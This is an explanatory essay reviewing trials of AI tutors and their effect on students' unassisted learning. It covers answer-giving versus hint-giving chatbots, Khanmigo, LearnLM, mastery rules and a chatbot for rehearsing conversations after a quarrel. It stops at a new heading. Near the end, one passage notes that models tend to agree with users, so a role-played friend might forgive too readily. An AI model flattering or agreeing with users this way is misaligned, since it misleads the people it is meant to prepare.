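*PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system for controlling how AI tutors respond, sorts tutors' moves into seven kinds, from open invitations such as "What else?" to stating the answer. It counts hints and partial steps among the moves that reveal part of the answer. The guarded tutor in this example set up the equation, so the student hasn't shown that they could do that alone. If they have to find a different parallel line in an exam a few minutes later, they may get stuck at the same place. The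 student who copied has not yet done any of the steps.

### What happened in the Turkish trial

Bastani and colleagues ran their trial in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions, covering around 15 percent of the semester's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

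The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three practice groups. The control group used textbooks and notes. The second group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the third used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, a leading model at the time.

GPT Base and GPT Tutor differed only in their system prompts. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes both prompts. The researchers instructed GPT Base to help the student through the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer usually got it. They instructed GPT Tutor to ask for the student's own work first, give as little information as possible, add more if the student was still stuck, and never provide the full solution. For each problem, teachers at the school had also supplied the correct solution, the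 mistakes students were likely to make and how to respond to them. For the parallel line problem, the teachers predicted that some students would give the slope as 2.

The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated by adding each chatbot's estimated effect to the control group's average.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
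| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, a difference of 5.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

GPT Tutor removed this harm but did not raise exam scores above the control group's. Students who used it scored an estimated 0.4 points lower, and given the margin of error, a true benefit of more than about 2 points is unlikely. Their practice scores had more than doubled, so a teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have thought GPT Tutor was very effective.

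The students also misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than their classmates, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam. Students' own reports are therefore poor evidence of how much a chatbot teaches them.

### Copying or bad answers?

GPT Base might have harmed learning because it was often wrong. The researchers asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51 percent of the time. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions in its prompt, so the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in what they withheld.

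Bastani and colleagues think copying mattered more than the chatbot's errors. Students asked GPT Base for the answer more than anything else. If its errors of logic had misled them, they should have done especially badly on exam questions that matched the problems it got wrong, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. Simple arithmetic mistakes also lowered practice scores about as much as mistakes in reasoning did, even though high-school students could have caught the arithmetic mistakes by checking.

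Current models rarely get school algebra wrong, so it matters how much of the harm would remain if the chatbot's answers were all correct. The researchers' figures imply that, on a problem GPT Base always solved correctly, students would score roughly 36 points higher in practice, as large a gain as with GPT Tutor, and roughly 3.5 points lower on the exam, instead of 5.4. That smaller loss is not statistically significant, so the Turkish trial alone can't establish that copying correct answers is harmful.

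The study also covered only one subject at one school, with exams straight after practice. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering." The published example supports this, since the prompt describes the student as learning about conditional propositions, a topic in logic, and then gives the model the problem about parallel lines.

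A better tutor might improve learning as well as avoid harming it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms of LearnLM, a tutoring model whose messages human tutors supervised. After help from LearnLM, students answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent after help from a human tutor alone. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6 percent, and were nearly certain that it beat pre-written hints. A person could override LearnLM when a student became frustrated, a safeguard that GPT Tutor's users did not have. The comparison also shows what the AI added to human tutoring, not how it compares with a textbook.

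### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, and gave it the solution to every problem, so wrong answers from the AI are unlikely to explain their results. They tested 1,222 American adults in three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Participants worked through problems, some with the AI in a sidebar and some without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

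In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the AI solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 74 percent in the control group. They also skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent for the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. That removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, where people who couldn't do fractions could get the answers from GPT-5. So the people left in the control group were probably better at fractions to begin with than those left in the AI group.

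The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone had help. It also gave the control group a sidebar that disappeared, in case the sudden change had put people off. The AI group answered 71 percent correctly and the control group 77 percent, a smaller gap than before but still significant. The AI group skipped 10 percent of questions and the control group 7 percent, which was not a significant difference. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76 percent correctly and the control group 89 percent, and the AI group skipped more often.

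It is fairly clear from these experiments that giving people correct answers can hurt their performance immediately afterwards. The evidence on whether the effect lasts is more mixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who don't work alone never find out what they are capable of. Both ideas seem plausible for schoolchildren, but the participants were adults earning a few dollars online. Many had no reason to care about fractions and no upcoming exam on them.

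How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. But some of that gap probably comes from differences between the people who chose to ask for answers and those who chose to ask for hints. The 12 percent who said they had not used the AI solved 89 percent, well above the control group, although neither group had any help. That difference must come mostly from the kind of person who declines help.

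Designers can influence how often people ask for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI help more often when each request cost them less. Those who asked did worse once help was no longer available, though this again compares people who chose to ask with people who chose not to. The researchers suggest that a chatbot could wait for a first attempt, delay its help a little or give only part of a hint.

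### Ten years of homework on one maths platform

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for signs of anything similar outside experiments, using data from ALEKS, a commercial maths platform that more than four million students use each year. They had 3.2 million records of how long students took over practice problems between 2015 and 2025, but didn't know which students had used a chatbot.

They got around this by comparing two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into ChatGPT in seconds. Problems that require reading and moving a graph inside ALEKS are much harder to hand over, at least to the chatbots of the first few years. If students had simply become faster, or ALEKS had changed, times should have fallen for both. If they were using chatbots, times should have fallen mainly for word problems, and only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In simplified form, the researchers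 estimated:

*log of time on a topic = the topic's usual level + that quarter's general level + β × quarters since ChatGPT (word problems only)*

The first two terms account for hard topics and for changes that affect everybody. The number β measures how quickly the time spent on word problems changed relative to the time spent on graph problems. For high-school students, β was −0.0341, so this relative time fell by about 3.4 percent every three months. After eleven quarters it had fallen by 31.3 percent, so a word problem that would have taken 100 seconds took about 69.

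The fall was 26.9 percent among college students and 9.0 percent among middle-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5, where children are about 10 or 11. Rismanchian and colleagues think the fall was larger among older students because they work alone more and have easier access to chatbots. Before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems compared with graph problems, so an existing trend can't explain the fall.

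A good explanation can also save time, so finishing faster is not necessarily bad. The researchers therefore looked at a college placement test that students sometimes take under supervision and sometimes at home. Students also became faster at word problems on this test, but only when unsupervised, which suggests that the extra speed came from something they could use only at home.

The researchers also used the supervised tests to measure knowledge. From 6,698 answers to questions that ALEKS had assigned at random, they estimated that the odds of answering a word problem correctly had fallen by 25 percent compared with graph problems. If 60 percent of students would have answered correctly before, a drop of that size would leave about 53 percent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 percent, which would raise the same 60 percent to about 74 percent.

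Chatbot use would explain why students got worse at word problems in a test centre but better at home, and it is hard to think of a curriculum change that would do both. But the fall in knowledge is much less certain than the fall in study time, because the plausible range for the drop in odds runs from 2 to 44 percent. The placement tests and the practice times also came from different students, so nobody has shown that the students who hurried their homework were the ones who later got questions wrong. There is evidence that high-school students spent less time, but no matching test of what they remembered. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

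The method will also become less useful. Newer models can read a graph from a screenshot, and some can operate a web browser, so students can increasingly give both kinds of problem to a chatbot.

### Which students gained in the physics trials

Averages can hide opposite effects on strong and weak students. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, looked for such differences in two five-week trials at a high school in southwest China. The school banned devices in class, so students marked on paper which physics problems they had got wrong, staff scanned the sheets, and students received printed hints written by AI. The hints pointed towards the relevant principle without giving formulas or final answers.

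In the first trial, the system gave students a problem again two and seven days after they reported failing it. One group received a booklet of AI hints and a separate booklet of workbook answers, a second received only the workbook answers, and a control group received neither. In the second trial, students had to ask for help. One group chose the kind of help, such as a hint, an explanation of a concept or more practice, while an algorithm chose for another group. The table gives the effects on final exam scores in standard deviations, relative to each trial's control group.

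| Earlier physics results | Required review, AI hints | Required review, answers only | Help on request, student chose | Help on request, system chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.38* | +0.31 |
| Middle third | +0.10 | −0.54* | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Bottom third | +0.67* | +0.74 | −0.20 | −0.02 |

\* Statistically significant.

On average, none of the four arrangements had a significant effect on scores. But weaker students seem to have gained from a routine that made them review their mistakes, and stronger students from being able to ask for help. That makes sense, because a student needs to understand quite a lot of physics to know what to ask.

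The case for the AI hints is weaker than the first column suggests. The bottom third gained at least as much from workbook answers, so repeating the failed problems may have helped them more than the hints did. Hints clearly beat plain answers only in the middle third, where the comparison was between groups of 14 and 10 students. The top third did almost as well when the algorithm chose their help. Dai and colleagues analysed 121 students in the first trial and 266 in the second, and dividing them into such small groups makes chance results likely.

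Higher scores also did not always come with more independence. In the first trial, the top third of students reported planning and monitoring their own studying less after either kind of required review, without any gain in marks. In the second trial, the bottom third reported less autonomy when they could choose their own help. These results come from questionnaires, but they suggest that schools should check whether students still organise their own work, even when hints never reveal an answer.

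### The chatbot's setting and the student's thinking

Fan proposes a framework that helps explain why studies of AI and learning often seem to disagree. It distinguishes the skill people already have and use AI to apply, called the "stock", from the process of acquiring a skill, called "formation". A good writer who is just starting to learn statistics is in both positions. Companies have millions of conversations that show how people, often skilled workers, use AI, but those records don't show what anyone can do without it. Fan calls this mismatch the stock-formation gap.

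The framework separates the work a person produces with AI, *Y*, from the change in what they can do alone:

*ΔK = K₁ − K₀*

Here *K₀* is their unassisted performance before using the AI, and *K₁* is their unassisted performance afterwards, ideally measured after a delay and on new problems. In the Turkish trial, practice scores measured *Y* and exam scores measured *K₁*. Because the researchers assigned classes at random, the difference between the groups' exam scores estimates the difference in *ΔK*. GPT Base raised *Y* but lowered *ΔK*.

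Fan also separates the interface that researchers or companies assign, *Z*, from the thinking the student does, *A*. A guarded tutor is one value of *Z*, but a student can use it passively by guessing until it confirms an answer. Another student can solve the parallel-line problem alone and use an answer-giving chatbot only to check the result. *A* includes several kinds of work (planning the solution, producing it, monitoring progress, and checking and correcting the result), and a student may do some of them and leave the rest to the chatbot.

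Bastani and colleagues randomised *Z*, so they can conclude that the choice of chatbot affected exam scores. Liu and colleagues randomised access to AI but let people decide how to use it, so their comparison of hint-seekers and answer-seekers is weaker evidence. None of the trials Fan reviewed randomised *A*. The idea that hints work by making students think is well supported by theory and consistent with most results, but no trial has tested it directly.

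An answer-giving chatbot can also help a student who uses it well. Fan cites a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which access to an AI assistant raised 211 students' unassisted test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who asked for explanations. In another trial Fan cites, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they studied. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied conventionally.

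Several companies offer "learning modes" that favour hints over answers, but Fan found no public evidence, up to mid-2026, on whether any of them improves what students can do alone. To fill this gap, Fan proposes giving students versions of the same model that supply answers, give hints, comment on an attempt or evaluate one. With students' consent, researchers would then link the conversations to later tests taken without AI.

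## Why students often ignore a tutor that withholds answers

A tutor that withholds answers can only make students think if they use it. A student in a hurry has a reason to open a chatbot that gives answers, but one that replies with questions means more work, and the student can choose not to open it. In a two-year trial in Tennessee, most students left the tutor closed most of the time, even right after a mistake.

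### Two years with Khanmigo

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, launched a guarded tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it in 18 middle schools between 2024 and 2026. The students were behind in maths and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other maths software.

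This arrangement removed most of the usual obstacles to using educational software. The students paid nothing, had time set aside and worked under a teacher's supervision. They practiced for an average of about 30 minutes a week, which is roughly what Khan Academy recommends. The typical American user of the site spends only a few hours a year on it.

Students used the tutor much less than the exercises. The researchers matched 563 students' messages from the second year with records of their work. Counting clicks on suggested prompts as messages, 96 percent of the students messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median student contacted it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

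| Kind of message | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Low-effort reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The short answers are hard to judge because a student who types "6 x 8" may be making as little effort as possible, or may be giving exactly the answer Khanmigo's question required. Only about one message in seven clearly shows a student asking about the maths or explaining a step.

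Oreopoulos and Low attribute the low use to people's tendency to put off effort that pays off only later, stick to their routines and avoid asking for help. Struggling students are the least likely to ask. Khan Academy's leaders, who have called Khanmigo "a non-event" for most students, also noticed that students often had trouble putting their questions into words. The trial can't show how much withholding answers contributed to the low use, because no group had a chatbot that gave answers. Students in the Turkish trial asked GPT Base for the answer more than anything else, so such a chatbot would probably have received more messages, but the extra messages wouldn't have helped students learn.

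### What Khanmigo added to the practice

Students in the grades that used Khan Academy and Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year than students in the other grades. In the second year, when the students using the tools practised more, the difference was about 0.08, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. These estimates are fairly uncertain. The two-year average was just short of statistical significance, although a separate analysis of gains within each term was statistically significant.

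The researchers also estimated an effect of 0.14 for a full year of participation. Students who caught up left the remedial sessions, but the researchers kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have removed the programme's successes. In the second year, students spent only about 61 percent of their terms in the sessions, and dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives roughly 0.14. This calculation assumes the programme did nothing for students after they left, so 0.14 is too high if what they had learned kept helping them.

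None of these figures measures the effect of Khanmigo alone, because the students also got Khan Academy exercises matched to their latest test results. Oreopoulos and Low compare their results with an earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor. In that study, an hour of practice raised scores by 0.0047 standard deviations on average, and by 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time best. The Tennessee students gained 0.0072 per hour, so practice could account for the whole improvement.

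The comparison doesn't rule out that Khanmigo helped. Weaker students usually gain less per hour of practice, yet these students gained more than the earlier average. The supervised sessions may explain that, or the tutor may have helped a little. The researchers lean towards the sessions, partly because students who chatted more did not improve more after the analysis adjusted for how many skills they had mastered. But a good tutor would help students master skills, so this adjustment could mask that benefit. A third group practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off would have made the tutor's effect clearer.

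A school may reasonably buy the package anyway. It costs about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring costs several thousand dollars and typically produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

### How a mastery rule makes copying useless

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on a smaller scale, in 20 schools in the same county. They built a practice platform called NUMI and tried it with 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 during a single maths lesson in March 2026. All students got the same kinds of videos, exercises and worked solutions, and some, chosen at random, also got an AI tutor. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned some students a mastery rule: they had to get three correct answers in a row before moving on. The researchers expected this rule to give students a reason to use the tutor.

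Suppose a student multiplies straight across to solve 3/4 ÷ 2/5 and answers 6/20. Without AI, NUMI shows the worked solution, which turns the second fraction over and multiplies to get 3/4 × 5/2 = 15/8. With AI, the tutor points out the likely misunderstanding and goes through the solution step by step, asking small questions such as which fraction to turn over. After further mistakes, NUMI alternates between these walkthroughs and the worked solution, where the student can click on any step for an explanation.

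Without the mastery rule, both students can glance at the explanation and soon go on to the next part of the assignment. Under the rule, the count goes back to zero, and the next question might be 5/6 ÷ 3/4. Copying 15/8 no longer helps, because the student has to know which fraction to turn over and get it right three times in a row. The student can't get the final answer from the AI tutor either. Before an attempt, the tutor offers only a hint about the first step, as a choice between two options, and the hint button then disappears until the student has tried two more questions.

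The rule made students work more. Among those without AI, it raised the number of questions completed in the first exercise from about five to ten. Under the rule, students with AI completed about three fewer questions than those without. After a mistake, however, they got the next attempt right 40 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for students without AI. They also needed about two further attempts to get a question right instead of three, but took eight minutes instead of five.

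These recovery figures are weaker evidence than the rest of the trial because they include only students who made mistakes, and the AI tutor affected which students did, partly through the hints they could request before answering. The researchers estimate that these hints explain most of the tutor's advantage after a mistake on the first question, but not all of its advantage after a mistake on the second.

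### What the students remembered a week later

About a week after the lesson, the students took a four-question test without the tutor. Two questions covered the topic they had practised and two covered a topic that only other students had practised. The table gives average results for the four groups, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Group | After a wrong answer | Got three in a row in the first exercise | Correct a week later, practised topic | Correct a week later, other topic |
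|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no mastery rule | Worked solution, can soon move on | 30% | 39% | 34% |
| AI, no mastery rule | Walkthrough, can soon move on | 28% | 37% | 32% |
| No AI, mastery rule | Worked solution, count restarts | 58% | 37% | 32% |
| AI, mastery rule | Walkthrough, count restarts | 57% | 39% | 33% |

The mastery rule nearly doubled the share of students who got three correct answers in a row, but it did not improve how much they remembered. Some students may have reached three by luck or by getting used to one type of question, and others may have understood the method and then forgotten it. A "mastered" label based on three correct answers is therefore a poor predictor of how a student will do on a test the following week.

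The most encouraging result for the AI tutor comes from students under the mastery rule, on the one test question that matched the first exercise. Of those with the AI tutor, 40.2 percent answered it correctly, compared with 37.0 percent of those without it. The difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The two groups scored almost the same on the matching question from the other topic, as expected if the tutor helped only with the practised material.

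The researchers had good reason to focus on the first exercise, because the slower students with AI often did not reach the second. But over both practised questions, the advantage shrinks to about two percentage points and is further from significance. In the table, students with both the tutor and the rule also did no better than students with neither, so the tutor may only have made up for a small loss caused by the rule. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

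Oreopoulos and colleagues also report that the tutor helped more on harder topics, where it raised the share of correct answers by a statistically significant 5.9 percentage points. But it is unclear what the difficulty labels measure, because students without AI scored 44 percent on the harder topics and only 30 percent on the easier ones. A single lesson and a four-question test also provide only limited evidence, and the same comparison over a whole term would be far more informative.

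### Starting the conversation for the student

NUMI avoids one weakness of Khanmigo by starting a walkthrough automatically when a student makes a mistake. Students with the tutor and the mastery rule went through an average of 2.3 walkthroughs and used the hint button twice. Of these students, 42 percent typed at least one real message about the maths. This is much more contact than most Khanmigo users had, although students may be more willing to try something new for one lesson than to keep using it for two years.

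Opening a chat window automatically does not seem to be enough to get students to use a tutor. In January 2026 Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened shortly after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to be active throughout practice, but the trial ended before schools received that version.

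In the British trial of LearnLM, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 used the maths platform Eedi. Pupils who got the first question of a unit wrong automatically received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM supervised by a tutor. The supervising tutors sent 76 percent of LearnLM's drafts after changing at most two characters.

This kind of help worked very well at first. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 93 percent of pupils who chatted with LearnLM got the question right on their second try, compared with 91 percent after a chat with a human tutor and 65 percent after a hint. These figures partly measure how well a tutor can steer a pupil through one particular question. By the start of the next topic, LearnLM's lead over the hints had shrunk from 28 percentage points to 10.

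Students will learn to avoid a tutor that withholds answers and keeps questioning them for too long. When human tutors edited LearnLM's drafts, their most common reason, in 44 percent of edits, was to change the pace so that the pupil did not become exasperated. LearnLM tended to probe further after a correct answer, and one tutor described the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

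It is uncertain how pupils would have behaved without the human tutors. Oreopoulos and Low point out that Eedi presented its tutor to pupils as a person, and most people find it harder to ignore a person than a chat window. The trial supports a service in which AI drafts messages for tutors, who can then help several pupils at once, but it provides less evidence about LearnLM working alone.

### Teachers, partners and helpers

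A trial in Sierra Leone built conversation with an AI into lessons. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers at Google and the education organisation Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that favours questions over answers. The trial involved 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. The researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly periods for eight weeks, and the rest had their usual lessons.

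The teachers set the aims of each lesson, wrote the first prompts and put questions on the board to help pupils continue. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device. One typed while the other took notes and helped to think, and they swapped roles in the next lesson. Afterwards the teacher led a class discussion. A pupil in this setting can't easily ignore the tutor, because a partner is waiting and the class will soon discuss the answers.

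Use was high in the Guided Learning classes, where 69 percent of pupils reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for and classes averaged about 15. Only 5 percent of the conversation, by volume, came from pupils mainly seeking direct answers. On tests by an outside firm, these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th, though the plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

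Fan found no public evidence that commercial learning modes improve what students can do alone. This trial now provides some, but it tested lessons built around such a mode, not the mode by itself. Careful preparation, pair work and the novelty of the devices could each have contributed to the result. All the teachers had received the same training before the researchers assigned the classes, so training alone is unlikely to explain the gains. The researchers describe the teachers' contribution as just as essential as Gemini.

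Stronger pupils gained more. The estimates imply that a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. The researchers suspect that low motivation, weak reading and little experience with computers held weaker pupils back. If so, a tutor that communicates in writing may be least useful to the pupils who most need tutoring.

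Adding a helper without redesigning the lesson achieved much less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 355 American elementary school children who had time set aside for an AI reading tutor. Some children worked alone, while others worked in small groups with a helper who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle school students in the other.

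Among the children who worked alone, 39 percent in one district and 47 percent in the other never used the reading tutor. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, far below the 30 minutes the provider recommends. Children with helpers used it for one more minute a week in the first district and over four more in the second, and they read 71 to 80 percent more stories. Their reading scores did not improve, which is unsurprising because the helpers added less than two hours of reading over the whole programme.

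The children who used the tutor on their own tended to be better readers already. Withheld answers are only part of the problem, since young children in these trials ignored a reading programme that had no homework answers to give. Holding the sessions and having an adult get the children started may have mattered more than anything in the software.

### Choosing the next problem

A University of Pennsylvania team tried to keep students interested by adjusting which practice problems they got, without changing how the tutor talked to them. The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, describes the team's trial with nearly 800 Taiwanese high school students in an online Python programming course. All the students used the same tutor, which withheld answers. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem based on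 their earlier answers, how often they revised their code and the quality of their conversations with the tutor.

The second group did better in the final exam. They also spent about three minutes longer on each problem and about an hour on each module, compared with half an hour or less for the first group. The researchers think the better-matched problems kept students engaged. The extra practice may explain much of the gain, but getting students to practise longer was part of the aim.

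Angel Chung, who invented the system, explains its appeal by saying that students "usually don't know what they don't know", so they can't always ask for the help they need. An algorithm can select the next problem without being asked. Beginners gained most, while students who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed order. The often quoted gain of six to nine months of schooling comes from converting statistical units, which Chung calls "not a perfect estimate". The students had also volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, so they were probably more willing to practise than the students in Tennessee's remedial sessions.

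### What motivated adults can learn in an hour

If low use is the main limit on AI tutors, they should do much better with people who are willing to talk to them. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,383 paid adults, most of them students recruited through the careers platform Handshake. Participants took a practice version of the maths or verbal part of the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. They then spent an hour working with one of 13 AI tutors, talking to an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Afterwards, they took a second test with new questions and no help.

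People with an AI tutor improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. Their gains were within 0.6 points of those from human tutoring, and the researchers judged the two statistically equivalent overall and in maths. The verbal results were less certain. Gemma 4 31B, one of the cheapest models, matched the human tutors at a computing cost of about seven cents per session.

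An AI model can therefore tutor about as well as a human expert for an hour when the learner cooperates. But the trial had no group that simply practised GRE questions, so, like the Khanmigo trial, it can't show how much of the benefit came from the conversation and how much from practice. The researchers tested people immediately afterwards and did not check what they remembered later. They also excluded sessions with low effort, very rapid answers or frequent switching to other browser tabs. That is sensible in a study of how well models teach, but a school would have to deal with this behaviour.

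The trial also suggests that a tutor's speed affects how much people use it. The average wait ranged from about two seconds with the fastest model to 31 seconds with the slowest, and people with faster tutors sent more messages. In the maths sessions, more messages went with more correct practice, which in turn went with larger gains. Faster models differ in other ways too, so the link between speed and use is only a correlation. Oreopoulos and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their own trial, where NUMI ran slowly early in the week. The AI tutor's advantage a week later was somewhat larger among students who had used it on the faster days, although that difference could easily be due to chance. A school could run a simple test by giving some classes a faster model and counting how often students ask for help.

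## Chatbots for reflection and for practising conversations

A tutor that withholds answers leaves the thinking to the student. A chatbot could do something similar for a teenager who has quarrelled with someone. It could help them work out what to say, let them rehearse it, and then end the conversation so that they can go and say it. Companion chatbots are built to keep the conversation going, whereas a chatbot designed for rehearsal succeeds only if the teenager talks to somebody else afterwards. Researchers have tested several parts of the rehearsal design separately, mostly with adults and university students.

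### One quarrel, step by step

Imagine that Amira, who is 14, sees photos of a sleepover at her friend Josie's house. Nobody invited her. She writes in their group chat that it's nice to know who her real friends are, and Josie leaves the chat. That evening Amira tells a chatbot that Josie is fake.

The chatbot says that finding out from a photo sounds painful, then asks Amira to list what happened in order. This helps her separate what she knows (the sleepover, the photos, her own comment) from her guess that Josie wants to drop her.

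Next, the chatbot asks how Josie might describe the same day. Amira says Josie wouldn't care. When the chatbot asks for another possibility, Amira remembers that Josie's mother allows only three guests, and that nine people read the comment. The chatbot has heard only Amira's side, so it should say that it can't tell her which explanation is right.

Amira then drafts a message: "You always leave me out and you need to say sorry." The chatbot only points to the word "always" and asks whether Amira regrets anything herself. If it wrote an apology for her, she would get no practice, and Josie might find out. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people felt less heard once they learned that a supportive message came from an AI. Amira rewrites the message to say that she felt left out, that she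 is sorry for commenting in front of everyone, and that she would like to talk.

For the rehearsal, the chatbot plays Josie, who answers that Amira made her look horrible. Amira types that Josie started it. The chatbot drops the role and points out that Amira defended herself before acknowledging that Josie was embarrassed. On her second attempt, Amira acknowledges the embarrassment first.

Finally, the chatbot asks Amira when and where she will talk to Josie. Amira decides to find Josie before the first lesson on Thursday, and to tell her own older sister if the talk goes badly. The chatbot wishes her luck and does not offer a third rehearsal. If Amira had described threats or violence instead of a quarrel, the chatbot should have directed her to an adult.

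The rehearsal is probably the hardest part to build. Models tend to agree with users, so the pretend Josie may forgive Amira at the first "sorry", which would prepare Amira badly for the real Josie. A company would have to test whether the character stays annoyed for a realistic length of time.

### Practice with and without feedback

Kumar and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, with 968 American adults aged 18 to 86 (average 46). Each participant had three four-minute text conversations with GPT-4o and was asked to support the character it played. The characters had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt unappreciated at work, or had a parent who was ill with cancer or had just died.

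The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group got no feedback between conversations. Another watched two videos by a communication expert, which lasted 92 seconds in total. A third received comments from an AI coach that had access to the conversation and could answer questions about it, and the fourth got both the videos and the coach. A language model then rated six behaviours from 1 to 5 and combined them:

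*score = (invites the person to say more + validates feelings + shows understanding) − (gives unasked advice + talks about oneself + dismisses feelings)*

Someone with ratings of 4, 3 and 3 on the helpful behaviours and 3, 1 and 1 on the unhelpful ones would score 5.

| Feedback between conversations | Average gain, in standard deviations | Share who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison group | 2.9% |
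| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 | 26.3% |

A gain of 0.98 standard deviations is very large for such a short exercise. "Reliably improved" means that a person's score rose by more than measurement error would normally explain. By that strict standard, nearly four in five people who used the AI coach did not clearly improve, so the large average gain probably combines big changes in some people with small ones in many.

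People who practised without feedback hardly improved. Companion apps offer endless role-play but don't usually give feedback, so a teenager who rehearses arguments with a character every night may get no better at them, although three short conversations can't show what months of role-play would do.

The participants were also poor judges of their own conversations. Afterwards, 87 percent thought they had shown understanding, but the model rated only 9 percent as doing so effectively. People who described themselves as more empathetic scored no better. Amira may feel very sorry but send a message that doesn't show it, and she is unlikely to notice without help.

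The scores need some caution because the coach and the scoring model were both GPT-4o and used the same six criteria, so participants may partly have learned what the scoring model rewards. To check, the researchers asked 150 other people to choose between pairs of conversations. When two conversations differed by five points, people preferred the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time, but when they differed by one point, the choice was close to chance. The coach raised scores by about 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues say this would lead an observer to prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the choices implies roughly 58 percent. Other people therefore tend to prefer the later conversations, but the improvement is less obvious to them than 0.98 suggests.

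People reused one of the coach's full suggested sentences in only 1.3 percent of conversations, though about a quarter of conversations contained a short phrase such as "it sounds like". Adults may not notice that phrase from a colleague, but a 14-year-old might well notice it from a friend who has never talked that way.

For Amira's purposes, the trial's main gap is that it tested comforting someone but not making up after a conflict. None of the characters was angry with the participant, and the researchers note that they did not study close friends or family. They also measured the gains within a session of about 20 minutes, in conversations with an AI. The videos alone produced more than half of the coach's gain, so a school could start with a short lesson on listening and add the chatbot only if it helps further.

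### Getting from a question to a change

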